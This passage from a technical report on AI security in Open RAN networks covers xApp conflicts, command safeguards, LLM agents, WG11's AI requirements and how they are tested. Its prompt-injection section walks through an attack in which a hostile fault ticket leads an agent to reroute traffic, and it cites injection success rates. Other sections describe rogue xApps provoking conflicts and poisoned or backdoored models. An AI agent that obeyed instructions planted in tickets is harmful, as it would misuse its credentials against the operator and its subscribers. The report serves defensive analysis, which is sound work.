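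*ZT-RIC* (2024) applies encrypted processing to an interference xApp, with a target round-trip time of under one second. That would suit only the slowest near-real-time loops. Encryption can also hinder other defences, because a RIC can't check whether a measurement is within the normal range if it can't read it.

#### Secure multi-party computation

Suppose two operators that share a site want to know their total number of users. Operator A has 120 and splits this into two random-looking parts, 500 and −380. Operator B splits its 80 into −200 and 280. One computer adds the first parts and gets 300, and another adds the second parts and gets −100. Together they give the correct total, 200, though neither computer saw either operator's figure. (Real systems choose the parts so that neither reveals anything on its own.)

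However, Operator A can subtract its own 120 from the total and learn that B has 80. The method protects the inputs during the calculation but can't prevent someone from inferring them from the result. Adharapurapu and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with differential privacy when the parties publish a model or detailed predictions. Nelufule and colleagues found no O-RAN study that combined both methods with federated learning. They propose such a system, but its 92% accuracy figure is a projection.

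#### Turning measurements into images

Adharapurapu and colleagues also propose converting measurements into images before sharing them, and argue that recipients couldn't recover private information as long as the conversion method stayed secret. Their example gives much weaker protection. It uses each measurement's minimum and maximum to rescale its values to pixel values, which preserves the pattern over time. Anyone who knows two different original values and their pixel values can work out the scale and recover the rest. Even without the original numbers, a daily rhythm of movement and phone use could identify a subscriber.

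## From model output to network command

A traffic-steering model might predict that a phone would get 12 Mbit/s in its current cell and 20 Mbit/s in a neighboring one. The prediction affects the network only when an xApp turns it into a command and a base station carries it out. Other apps may be changing the same cells at the same time, so the result can be harmful even if the model and its data are sound.

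### The path of a command

O-RAN gives the near-real-time RIC a conflict mitigation function, whose job is to detect and resolve contradictory decisions by different xApps. O-RAN SC's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) describes a version for the O-RAN Software Community's open-source RIC. A command passes through these steps:

1. The xApp combines the model's output with the operator's A1 policy and chooses an action, such as a handover.
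2. It can send a guidance request to the conflict manager, naming the phone and the settings it wants to change.
3. The conflict manager checks its record of recent commands and guidance requests for the same settings, and replies.
4. If there is no conflict, the xApp sends a control request. Otherwise it should drop the command.
5. The RIC forwards the request to the base station and sends a copy to the conflict manager, which records the new settings and starts a timer. When the time runs out, it clears the record.
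6. The base station carries out the command or returns an error.

Step 2 is optional. An xApp that skips it can still send its command, and the conflict manager receives a copy but can't block the command. The design therefore works only for xApps that complete this step.

The reply format is also easy to misread. Its main field is "isRequestConflicting", but O-RAN SC defines "true" to mean that the command will not cause a conflict. A developer who relied on the name would send the conflicting commands and drop the others.

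The O-RAN ALLIANCE enhanced the guidance services in version 8.0 of its RIC architecture, from February 2026, so newer software may work differently.

### Three kinds of conflict

O-RAN distinguishes three kinds of conflict between xApps.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two xApps set the same parameter differently | One switches a cell off and another switches it on |
| Indirect | They set different parameters that affect the same part of the network's operation | One tilts an antenna while another changes the cell's handover offset |
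| Implicit | Their decisions interfere in a way that is hard to see | One improves service for a group of users while another minimises handovers |

Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect because the RIC can check whether two commands name the same parameter. To detect indirect conflicts, the RIC has to monitor the network after the commands take effect, according to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024). Implicit conflicts may take long monitoring to find.

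Suppose an energy-saving xApp switches off any cell with a load below 10%, while a traffic-steering xApp sends phones to the emptiest cell nearby. When one cell's load falls to 8%, the steering xApp moves 30 phones into it. A moment later, the energy-saving xApp acts on the same 8% reading and switches the cell off. All 30 phones have to find another cell at once, and some may lose their calls.

This is an indirect conflict, since one xApp changes a phone's serving cell and the other changes the cell's power state. The 2023 conflict manager would not detect it because it compares only identical settings, tracks phones but not yet cells, and doesn't yet support the E2 service for configuring cells.

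### Ping-pong handovers and misconfiguration

Yungaicela-Naula, Sharma and Scott-Hayward (2024), in *Misconfiguration in O-RAN*, illustrate an indirect conflict with two well-known functions. A load-balancing xApp spreads phones evenly among cells, and a robustness xApp tries to prevent lost connections. Both affect when a phone changes cells. Leaving out some details, a handover happens when:

neighbour's signal + offset > current cell's signal + hysteresis

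The load-balancing xApp raises a cell's offset to attract phones. The robustness xApp adjusts how long the handover condition must hold and the hysteresis, a margin that prevents handovers for tiny gains.

Suppose a phone receives cell A at −95 dBm and cell B at −96 dBm, and the hysteresis is 3 dB. Cell A is busy, so the load-balancing xApp gives B an offset of 5 dB. The phone moves to B, because −96 + 5 = −91 is greater than −95 + 3 = −92. When B fills up, the xApp removes the offset, but the phone stays in B, because −95 isn't greater than −96 + 3 = −93.

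Now suppose the robustness xApp has lowered the hysteresis to 0.5 dB so that phones leave failing cells sooner. When the offset disappears, the phone goes back to A, because −95 is greater than −95.5. Cell A becomes busy again and the cycle repeats, a "ping-pong" that neither change would cause alone.

The case study used an existing dataset covering 19 base stations and plotted two of them. The load stayed balanced and connection failures stayed close to zero, but phones kept switching back and forth between stations. Each xApp met its own goal, so an engineer who checked only load and connection failures would have found nothing wrong.

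Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues proposed a remedy but didn't test it. One xApp collects performance data and another looks for sudden drops. A third searches a log of recent commands for the xApps responsible, and a fourth resolves the conflict. This system would react only after service had degraded. They also reported that no RIC, open-source or commercial, included conflict detection at the time, although O-RAN SC had described a partial implementation the year before.

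Other researchers have tried to resolve conflicts. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, simulated a framework for all three kinds of conflict. The framework significantly improved network performance but made the network slightly less reliable. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) evaluated such a framework on a testbed. It describes one simple rule, under which the RIC prioritizes one xApp and rejects conflicting commands from the others.

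Conflicts between apps are one form of misconfiguration, which also includes open default ports and disabled encryption. Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues cite an industry study in which one in three successful attacks on 4G networks resulted from faulty equipment configuration. In another study they cite, misconfiguration accounted for 31% of server downtime problems, compared with 15% for software faults. Neither figure comes from O-RAN, but O-RAN has more vendors and software versions to fit together, so there's little reason to expect fewer configuration problems there.

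Some of these mistakes are easy to find. An operator can test whether A1 encryption is on by trying to connect without it. Poor throughput is harder to diagnose, since many different faults can cause it.

### How an attacker could provoke a conflict

Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues warn that a rogue xApp could cause a denial of service by issuing commands that conflict with those of legitimate xApps. If the conflict manager detected only direct conflicts, the attacker could evade detection by changing a different parameter with the same effect. For instance, a rogue xApp could counteract another xApp's handover offset by tilting the antenna.

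The safeguards themselves could help an attacker:

- **Guidance requests:** The open-source conflict manager records these as well as commands. A rogue xApp might be able to block others by repeatedly requesting guidance about settings that it never changes. The timer would clear each record, but the xApp could ask again.
- **Priority rules:** An attacker who took over the highest-priority xApp would also gain the power to have other xApps' commands rejected.

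An attacker might not need an xApp. A compromised base station could report a load that alternates between 9% and 11%, repeatedly crossing the 10% threshold. The energy-saving xApp would then switch the cell off and on while the steering xApp tried to fill it with traffic, even though both were working as designed.

The resulting commands would look normal. An instruction to switch off cell 14 may save power at 3 a.m. and cut off a crowd at 6 p.m. on the day of a football match. Both messages have the same format, come from an authorised xApp and name a real cell. To tell them apart, the RIC would need data on how many people are in the area and how much traffic the neighbouring cells can carry.

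### Limits on what a command can do

Some safeguards act on the model's output, regardless of what caused a bad decision. The table compares O-RAN's rules, mainly from ETSI's version 9.1, with the time available in the near-real-time loop.

| Safeguard | What O-RAN does | Fast enough for the near-real-time loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted ranges | Defines valid values for E2 messages, but leaves tighter safety limits to vendors and operators | Yes |
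| Rate limits | Requires them for data that enters the RIC, but leaves limits on outgoing commands to vendors | Yes |
| Rule-based fallback | Requires base stations to keep working if the RIC fails, but omits fallback from a bad model | Yes, if the rules are always ready |
| Simulated copy of the network | Omits it from the security requirements | Not for each command, but useful before deployment |
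| Rollback | Covers software updates, but leaves reversing commands to vendors | Sometimes, but only after the command has taken effect |
| Human approval | Leaves it to operators | No |

#### Ranges and rate limits

A range check on a single command can miss harm that builds up over several commands. Switching off one cell may be fine, but switching off six neighbouring cells leaves a coverage hole. The RIC could cap the number of cells that are off at once in each area. In the power-saving attack described earlier, a daytime cap of one would have halved the number of cells lost.

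Rate limits would reduce ping-pong handovers. If an xApp moved a phone every second, a limit of one handover every 10 seconds would cut 60 handovers a minute to 6. But a phone on a fast train may need several handovers in quick succession. The limit should therefore apply only to the xApp's commands, so that the base station can still hand the phone over when its signal is failing.

#### Fallback and rollback

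When an xApp misses its deadline or dropped calls rise sharply, the operator could block its commands and let the base station's own software take over. The threshold is hard to choose because an overly sensitive one would let an attacker disable a useful xApp by causing a few failures, while a lax one would leave subscribers with poor service for longer.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE has begun to study failures more broadly. Its *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025* lists a first report on resiliency, and in July 2026 the alliance added use cases such as a standby distributed unit. A standby unit helps when hardware or software stops working, but not if the RIC sends the same bad command to the replacement.

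Reversing a command requires a record of the earlier settings. Even then, another xApp may have adapted to the new settings, so restoring the old ones could start a new conflict. A rollback also cannot restore a call that has already dropped.

#### Simulation and human approval

A network digital twin is a simulated copy that receives data from the real network. An operator can use it to run several xApps together and look for conflicts before deploying them. Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues recommend this but warn that a twin needs precise models and huge amounts of storage and computing power. Like other tests before deployment, a twin would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor.

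Human approval suits slower decisions. If an engineer took 30 seconds to review a command, a 1-second control loop would run 30 times in that period and a 10-millisecond loop 3,000 times. For these loops, engineers can instead approve limits in advance, such as which cells an xApp may never switch off. They can review rApp policies individually, because a short delay there usually does no harm.

### Turning instructions into policies

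Operators are starting to manage networks with large language models, which process and generate text. A model that can also call other software and act on the results is called an agent. An agent could run as an rApp or give instructions to rApps.

For example, an engineer might write, "Save energy in the east district tonight, but keep the hospital at full service." The agent would look up the cells, check their traffic, draft an A1 policy and submit it. The near-real-time RIC would then apply the policy through its xApps. Even without an attacker, the agent might overlook a cell that serves the hospital from across the district boundary, and the resulting policy would still be correctly formatted.

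The O-RAN ALLIANCE calls such a statement of what the operator wants an "intent". Its work covers intents whether or not a language model interprets them. Its *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* (2025) reports that a study of intents had begun to cover conflicting intents, and announces a first study of conflicts between A1 policies. In February 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE added intent-driven management to its detailed use cases.

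An agent also needs accurate feedback on whether its policy worked. The near-real-time RIC can report that it isn't enforcing a policy and give a reason, but one of the three available reasons is "other". The RIC may also report that a policy is in force when an xApp interprets it differently from the agent. The agent could then respond to poor results by making the policy stricter, which wouldn't fix the difference in interpretation.

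#### Systems in 2025 and 2026

Participants in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's autumn 2025 PlugFest, a series of tests by 64 companies in 19 laboratories, demonstrated an autonomous agent for network operations, according to AAP. They also tried compact generative models for testing O-RAN equipment.

IEEE ComSoc reports that Nokia unveiled six agents that sort incoming events and find the causes of faults, and that it plans to launch them commercially in September 2026. Engineers can also ask Nokia's software questions about the network in plain language and have it write diagnostic code. A wrong diagnosis wastes time and may lead an engineer to make a bad change. An agent that can submit policies itself could make the same change across hundreds of cells before anyone noticed.

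*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues for giving agents this larger role, but concludes that they will remain too vulnerable for real networks without provable limits on their actions and much more research into safeguards. Most operators in the Analysys Mason survey seem less cautious, given their plans for agents that coordinate rApps.

### Prompt injection

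An ordinary xApp reads numbers in fixed fields. An agent built on a language model also reads text, and the model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by adding instructions to text that the model processes.

*Skill-Inject* (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the user types the hostile instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in outside material that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of another program. Indirect injection matters more for an rApp because the attacker doesn't need an account on the operator's system.

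Suppose an operator's agent reads customers' fault reports and adjusts the network. An attack could work like this:

1. The attacker submits a complaint about slow service. It includes a sentence telling the agent that cell 14 is faulty and that it should move all traffic elsewhere.
2. The agent reads the ticket while investigating an unrelated fault nearby and treats the sentence as an instruction.
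3. It drafts a policy that keeps phones out of cell 14 and submits it with its own valid credentials.
4. The near-real-time RIC finds that the policy has the right format and valid values, and the xApps follow it.

System logs, other vendors' software and information supplied by phones could carry the same sentence. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* warns about all three. It also warns about TeleMCP, a common protocol agents use to exchange information across the RAN, the core network and the links between them. A successful injection at one base station could spread through TeleMCP to the rest of the network.

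#### How often it works

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six cooperating agents. The attacker controlled some of the text that at least one agent read, but none of the agents themselves.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in another program's response | 44% |
| Instructions passed in messages between agents | 31% |
| Instructions that spread through the agent that assigns the work | 28% |

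The last attack worked least often but did the most damage when it succeeded, because one compromised agent could misdirect all the others.

An attacker who can write to a log can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would give:

1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82%

Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a defence that blocks one may block similar ones. The tested system was also unrelated to telecoms, so these rates can't predict how often an attack on an rApp would succeed. *NetInjectBench* (2026) is more relevant because it benchmarks indirect injection against agents that use tools to run networks.

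*A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that attackers could use carefully written questions to get a telecom model to reveal configuration data, network layout or customer records.

#### Limiting the damage

Telling an agent to ignore all instructions in outside text would make it less useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that some tasks depend on such text, such as following a configuration file. The agent must then decide which instructions are legitimate, and an attacker can write hostile instructions that fit the task.

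A safer arrangement is to let the agent draft policies but not submit them. Ordinary software would check each draft against fixed limits, such as a list of cells that must stay on, and an engineer would approve anything unusual. Because the software would process only the finished policy, text in a ticket couldn't cause it to make an exception. It would still pass a harmful policy that stayed within the limits, and an engineer who sees 200 drafts a day may start approving them without reading them closely.

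### Risks missing from the AI threat list

Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list for applications that use large language models, which is a different list from the one WG11 used. The language model list also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions or independence than its task requires.

The next table compares the risks in this section with the 37 AI threats in version 5 of WG11's threat model.

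| Risk | Is it in WG11's AI list? |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not by name, though altered live inputs (IM-2) could be read to include it |
| Injection that spreads from one agent to another | No |
| An agent with too many permissions | No, although WG11's general access rules apply |
| An agent that misunderstands an honest instruction | No |
| A model that reveals confidential data when questioned | Yes (IM-4) |
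| Conflicts between xApps | No, but the document covers them among its threats to the near-real-time RIC |

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's July 2026 summary of version 9.0 lists new threats to security configuration, the D2 interface and time synchronisation. It doesn't mention language models or agents.

Rules on conflicts are further along but still incomplete. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) lists a first report on conflict mitigation, which covers only commands that xApps send over E2 and recommends writing binding specifications later. Santos notes in *O-RAN Forensics* that there is still no standard method. A first report on conflicts over R1, the interface that an agent running as an rApp would use, followed in July 2026. Like the threat model, both reports are technical reports, so their recommendations aren't binding.

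## The O-RAN requirements for AI and how they are tested

WG11 turned its 2024 analysis of AI threats into requirements. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's summaries of the requirements document list eight AI entries for version 11.0 (February 2025) and fourteen for version 14.0 (February 2026).

### The fourteen entries

The summaries name the entries without defining them, so the explanations here follow the usual meaning of each term.

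| Entry | Usual meaning | First summary to list it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integrity, confidentiality, authentication and authorisation | Protect models from changes and copying, and control who can use them | 2025 |
| AI authentication and authorisation | Verify the identity of AI systems and limit what they may do | 2025, printed as "A1" |
| Secure data sourcing, sanitisation and transformation | Use trusted sources, remove suspicious values and convert inputs to a safer form | 2025 |
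| Data poisoning prevention | Keep altered data out of training | 2025 |
| Adversarial training | Train the model on altered inputs with correct labels | 2025 |
| Differential privacy | Add noise so that outputs reveal little about one person | 2025 |
| Model splitting | Divide a model, or its training, into parts | 2025 |
| Feature selection training | Choose which measurements the model learns from | 2025 |
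| Model distillation | Train one model on the outputs of another | 2026 |
| Model agility via retraining | Be able to retrain and replace a model quickly | 2026 |
| Model ensemble methods | Combine the predictions of several models | 2026 |
| Explainable models | Show which inputs led to a decision | 2026 |
| Energy and latency obfuscation | Hide what power use and timing reveal | 2026 |
| Robust AI/ML models | Keep working when inputs are unusual or altered | 2026 |

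The list mixes goals with techniques, although O-RAN normally treats goals as requirements and techniques as controls. "Data poisoning prevention" is a goal that a vendor could reach in several ways. Adversarial training and distillation are techniques, so they would normally be controls. "Robust AI/ML models" is broad enough to include most of the other entries.

"Model splitting" could mean two different things. A developer might put some layers of a neural network on one machine and the rest on another, which makes the model harder to steal because neither machine holds all of it. Or the developer might train separate models on separate parts of the data, which limits the effect of poisoning. A vendor could do either and claim to have met the requirement.

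The O-RAN ALLIANCE places these entries among its cross-platform requirements, which apply to every O-RAN component and interface. Read literally, that includes the radio unit, which doesn't run models. The entries also don't specify who must meet them. Only an xApp's supplier can use adversarial training on the original model, while preventing poisoning after deployment depends mostly on the operator and the SMO vendor.

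### "A1" or "AI" authentication

The 2025 summary table lists "A1 authentication and authorization" under AI security, while the 2026 table has "AI" in place of "A1". "AI" is probably right, because the text of the 2025 update includes access to models in its list of AI requirements and names A1 authentication as a separate addition. A1 also already has its own column in the table of interface protections.

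"AI authentication" may also apply to AI systems that act on the network, such as an agent that submits A1 policies. The entry above it already covers authentication for models, so this one would seem partly redundant if it covered only models. The difference matters little in practice because O-RAN requires authentication on A1 either way.

### Mandatory, but without numbers

In O-RAN specifications, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a vendor can leave out. The O-RAN ALLIANCE doesn't allow "must", except in quotations. In July 2026, WG11 changed "shall" to "should" for two algorithms used in SSH, a protocol for remote administration, so a product can now conform without them.

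Both summaries list the AI entries under the heading "Mandatory Requirements". They mark some other protections as optional, including MACsec encryption on the Open Fronthaul, so the heading probably means that "shall" applies to the AI entries. However, one entry may cover several clauses, and these may mix requirements with recommendations, as the accelerator rules described earlier do. An operator that wants to hold a vendor to an AI requirement should cite the specific clause and check whether it says "shall".

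The summaries also contain no performance figures, such as a value of ε for differential privacy, the size of input change that adversarial training must withstand, the share of poisoned data that a model must tolerate, or a deadline for retraining.

### The ETSI editions are older

A vendor can conform to the ETSI edition of the requirements without meeting any of the fourteen AI entries. Its table of contents lists clauses for the SMO, both RICs, the base station's units, the O-Cloud, the interfaces, software packages, logs and certificates, but none for AI.

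ETSI republished all four WG11 documents in May and June 2025, including the *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025), the *O-RAN Security Protocols Specifications* (2025) and the O-RAN ALLIANCE threat model.

| Document | ETSI edition | O-RAN, February 2025 | O-RAN, February 2026 | O-RAN, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and controls | 9.1 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Protocols | 9.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
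| Tests | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Threat model | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Each ETSI edition was two versions behind the O-RAN ALLIANCE's current one when it came out, and six behind by July 2026. The alliance publishes its documents in three batches a year, called trains, according to its *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026). At one version per train, a lag of six versions is about two years.

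The gap may have grown since, as the O-RAN ALLIANCE announced 66 more new or updated documents on its *Statements and Announcements* page on October 11, 2026. ETSI could also issue newer editions, so a buyer should check both catalogues and write the version number into the contract.

ETSI accepted the text from the O-RAN ALLIANCE "as is" and gives no warranty that it is complete. The ETSI edition is still useful as a stable text from a recognised standards body, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE treats ETSI's publication as a sign that the specifications are mature. ATIS, a North American standards body, has also published the four documents.

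The version of the security specifications matters more as other organisations rely on O-RAN conformance. NIST's *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, describes how components that conform to the alliance's security specifications support an agency's cybersecurity goals. Conformance to version 9.1 alone would give an agency no evidence that the equipment's AI models were secure.

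### Matching requirements to threats

Neither summary links the AI requirements to particular threats or names separate controls for them. The next table matches the requirements to threats by what each technique does, and adds the closest general control and a conventional way to test it. A dash means no general control addresses the typical form of the attack. Versions 11.0 and later may contain AI controls that the summaries leave out.

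| Threat family | AI requirement | General control | Conventional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Data sanitisation and transformation | Format, range and rate checks | Send invalid values |
| Data poisoning | Poisoning prevention, secure data sourcing | – | – |
| Membership inference | Differential privacy | – | – |
| Model stealing | Model confidentiality and access control | Mutual TLS and OAuth 2.0 | Try to connect without permission |
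| Model inversion | Differential privacy | – | – |
| Supply chain | Model integrity, secure data sourcing | Package signatures | Submit an altered package |
| Output integrity | Model integrity | Package signatures | Submit an altered package |
| Model poisoning | Model integrity | Package signatures | Submit an altered package |
| Model skewing | Poisoning prevention, retraining | – | – |
| Transfer learning | – | – | – |
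| Energy and latency | Energy and latency obfuscation | Alarms for abnormal resource use | Overload the RIC |
| Evasion | Adversarial training, distillation, ensembles, feature selection | – | – |

Six of the twelve threat families have neither a general control nor a conventional test, and WG11 rated at least one threat in each of those six as High. The three families in which WG11 rated every threat Medium (input manipulation, model stealing, and energy and latency) have both a general control and a conventional test. Conventional security covers these three better because an attacker usually has to send something invalid, use something without permission or put an unusual load on the system.

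The filled cells cover only part of each threat. Signature checks, for instance, miss a backdoor that was in the package before signing. An alarm for abnormal resource use, which the alliance had made mandatory by 2026, could reveal an attack that overloads a model with computationally demanding inputs, but it wouldn't detect someone measuring how long the model takes to answer.

Transfer learning is the only family without a requirement of its own. The requirements for model integrity and secure data sourcing could apply to a pretrained model, but no entry mentions pretrained models or looking for hidden triggers. The monitoring rules cover resource use, attacks on authentication and floods of traffic, but don't include an alarm for a model whose decisions are getting worse.

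WG11's risk scores could hide these gaps, since WG11 explicitly takes existing requirements into account in version 9.0 of the threat model (July 2026). If WG11 lowered the likelihood of data poisoning from Medium to Low because a requirement covers it, the score would fall from 6 (High) to 3 (Medium), even if no laboratory could check whether a product met that requirement.

### Whether to require a technique without a target

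A vendor can easily meet a requirement to use a technique without using it effectively. It could use differential privacy with an ε so high that it protects nobody, or adversarial training with input changes too small to help, and still truthfully declare that it had met the requirement.

Still, there is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to vendors, because O-RAN applications differ too much for one technique to suit them all. The anomaly detector in the reference implementation is a random forest, so gradient-based adversarial training doesn't apply to it directly. An rApp that reads only cell loads may not need differential privacy, but one that learns from individual phones' movements may have a strong need for it. Some techniques also take too much computing time for an xApp with a 10-millisecond deadline.

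Techniques also go out of date. Distillation joined the list during 2025, although the attacks described earlier can defeat it. A vendor required to use it may spend effort that would do more good elsewhere. Some entries also conflict. Explaining each decision helps an engineer find a fault but also gives an attacker more information for copying the model.

These are good reasons not to prescribe techniques, and they apply to the current O-RAN list, but they aren't objections to setting targets. A requirement could specify how well the model must perform under a defined attack and leave the method to the vendor.

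OWASP's AI verification standard gives testers something to check, though it sets no universal threshold for robustness. Its chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* accepts adversarial training "or equivalent hardening techniques", where feasible, as long as the developer documents the settings and makes the procedure reproducible. At a stricter level, it requires tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the particular defence in use. The model may not become measurably less robust from one release to the next.

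A single target for the whole of O-RAN would be hard to justify. Losing 5% of correct decisions may be acceptable for an xApp that slightly adjusts data rates, but not for an rApp that switches off cells near a hospital. WG11 could define the test and let operators choose the threshold for each use case. A vendor that sells to many operators would then face many thresholds, but it could run the test once and publish its results at several attack strengths.

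### How a conventional security test works

ETSI's test document covers the product or system under test, the setup, the tools and the report, and then the individual tests. Four kinds of test apply specifically to the near-real-time RIC: recovery from denial of service, input validation and error handling, secure configuration, and logging and monitoring.

Input validation is the closest to an AI test. A laboratory could test the E2 checks described earlier like this:

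1. It connects a simulated base station to the RIC and confirms that the RIC accepts ordinary reports.
2. It sends a cell load of 140%, which is impossible.
3. It sends a report with missing or malformed fields.
4. It sends valid reports faster than the permitted rate.
5. It checks that the RIC keeps running and has logged each failed check.
6. It records the result, with the messages and logs as evidence.

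Another laboratory could repeat these steps and should get the same result. However, a RIC could pass even if small changes to valid readings could easily make an xApp running on it produce wrong outputs.

ETSI's document also includes fuzzing, in which a program sends large numbers of malformed or random messages to find one that causes a failure. Fuzzing works well for software that crashes on unexpected input, but it is a poor way to find evasion attacks because small random changes rarely alter a model's decision.

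#### Whether any test covers AI

ETSI's edition of the tests, version 7.0, is almost certainly too old to cover the AI requirements. The test document's version number has stayed two behind that of the requirements: the tests were at 9.0 and the requirements at 11.0 in February 2025, 12.0 and 14.0 a year later, and 13.0 and 15.0 in July 2026. Version 7.0 of the tests therefore corresponds to version 9.1 of the requirements, which has no AI clause.

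The O-RAN ALLIANCE's summaries of newer versions don't mention tests for poisoning or evasion. The 2025 summary includes security tests for xApps but describes no attack on their models. For version 13.0, the O-RAN ALLIANCE reports much more testing of MACsec, certificates and the Open Fronthaul, and stricter checks on logs. These changes are all additions, so WG11 didn't remove an AI test in that version, but nothing in the summary suggests that it added one.

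### What a test for an AI model would need

Testing an AI model means estimating how often it fails, which takes many examples and a specified attack, whereas a conventional test can often reveal a failure with one message.

Suppose an operator wants at most 5% of a traffic-steering model's correct decisions to change when an attacker alters each input by up to 0.05. The tester picks records at random, attacks each one and counts the changed decisions. If none change, the number of records, n, needed for 95% confidence is the smallest that satisfies:

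0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate under attack is below 5%, a tester needs 59 records without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. The result applies only to the attack used and to conditions like those in the sample. Adaptive attacks matter because almost any model would look safe against a weak attack.

Poisoning is harder to test because the attack happens before the model is finished. The tester would have to add false samples to the training data, run the supplier's training process and compare the new model with one trained on clean data. Comparing overall accuracy wouldn't reveal a backdoor, but a tester who chose the backdoor's trigger could measure how often it worked. The test requires access to the supplier's training software, so a laboratory that receives only a finished xApp can't run it.

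Differential privacy allows a neat check. Suppose a tester runs a membership inference attack on records that had an equal chance of being in the training data or left out. If the vendor's value of ε is genuine, and the small allowance δ is zero, then:

share of members flagged ≤ e^ε × share of non-members flagged

With ε = 0.5, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members should correctly flag no more than about 1.65% of members. If it flags 10% of members, the true ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, leaving aside sampling error. The check can disprove a vendor's figure but not confirm it, because a better attack might identify more members. The tester should also examine the noise and training settings the vendor used to calculate ε.

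Some of the fourteen entries are much harder to turn into tests. To test for "explainable models", a tester would need to define a good explanation, perhaps as one that lets an engineer identify the input that caused a bad handover. For "model agility", a tester could measure how long the operator takes to replace a faulty model, but the result would reflect the operator's organisation as much as the product.

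### Certification starts with the radio unit

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's certification programme is meant to let outside laboratories check a product against the security rules. For each type of product, a security assurance specification lists the requirements that apply and the tests to run. The alliance planned to write the first three specifications in 2026, for the radio unit, the distributed unit and the SMO, but its plan doesn't mention the near-real-time RIC.

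The specification for the radio unit came out in July 2026, with a security certificate and a standard form for vendors to declare what their products conform to. Other schemes, including the GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) and the version run by Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, can reuse the specification.

Starting certification with the radio unit makes sense because it is a separate physical product and operators had asked for better fronthaul security. But it is also the one unit of the base station that can't run an AI model, so a buyer can't use its certificate to assess the AI risks in the network.

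The SMO specification will be more relevant, because the SMO contains the non-real-time RIC and often holds the training data. It could include tests of how the platform admits rApps, protects stored models and controls access to training data. These tests would be useful even if none of them examined the models themselves.

A certificate for the near-real-time RIC would also have limits. The platform and its xApps usually come from different companies, so a certified RIC could run an untested xApp. The laboratory would also test only one version of a model that may change every month, and sending every retrained model back would defeat the purpose of retraining quickly. A more practical scheme could certify the training process and require the operator to run a fixed set of tests before each new model goes live.

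Researchers can use the alliance's vulnerability disclosure programme to report problems that certification misses. The programme accepts reports of flaws in O-RAN specifications and in the O-RAN Software Community's prototype software, so a backdoor in a commercial xApp would be for its supplier to handle.

### What operators asked for

In early 2025, the O-RAN ALLIANCE asked its member operators about their priorities for deployment, and WG11 used the answers to guide its work that year. None of the six security priorities concerned AI.

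| Operators' priority | Progress by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory support for TLS 1.3 | The rule for application interfaces now specifies TLS 1.3, where it used to accept 1.2 |
| Open Fronthaul requirements and tests | WG11 greatly expanded the MACsec tests |
| A certification programme | The first specification and certificate exist, for the radio unit |
| A more mature zero-trust architecture | The specifications reached the "Initial" stage |
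| O-Cloud requirements and tests | WG11 strengthened the rules on logs, software integrity and isolation |
| Certificate management across vendors | Requirements exist, and WG11 planned to refine the details in 2026 |

In a model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, "Initial" is the second of four stages, after "Traditional" and before "Advanced" and "Optimal". The assessment covers the specifications, so a network built from them could be at a lower stage. The model's five pillars are identity, devices, networks, applications and data. An xApp can satisfy good rules on identity and data access and still make bad decisions. WG11 also treats contextual information beyond identity as outside the scope of its specifications, which leaves operators to decide whether an app's unusual behaviour should affect its access.

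The operators polled were moving from evaluating O-RAN to deploying it, and a network with mismatched certificates may not work at all, even if its models are secure. The poll therefore doesn't show that they thought AI was safe. Priorities may also have changed since then, because many operators now plan to use AI agents.

WG11 has an active project on secure AI, but its 2026 plan lists AI security among its preparations for 6G. Meanwhile, more AI functions are becoming available to today's networks. In July 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE extended the R1 interface's functions for training and deploying models and added a use case for storing them. Its summary of the security requirements published at the same time mentions no changes for AI.

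## What 3GPP, ETSI and governments require

WG11's rules bind a company only if it has agreed to follow them, usually in a contract. Other standards and laws could also apply to a controller. 3GPP specifies the base stations that the controller controls, ETSI publishes general standards for AI security, and EU law puts duties on suppliers and operators whether or not their products conform to O-RAN.

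### 3GPP's study of AI in the RAN

3GPP has its own design for AI in the RAN that doesn't use a RIC. The operator's management system or a base station trains a model, and the base station runs it. Neighbouring base stations exchange related data over a link called Xn. The design covers energy saving, load balancing and handovers, which many xApps and rApps also handle.

3GPP's security group, SA3, examined the risks of this design in a technical report numbered TR 33.877. The November 2022 draft lists two key issues, user privacy and data poisoning.

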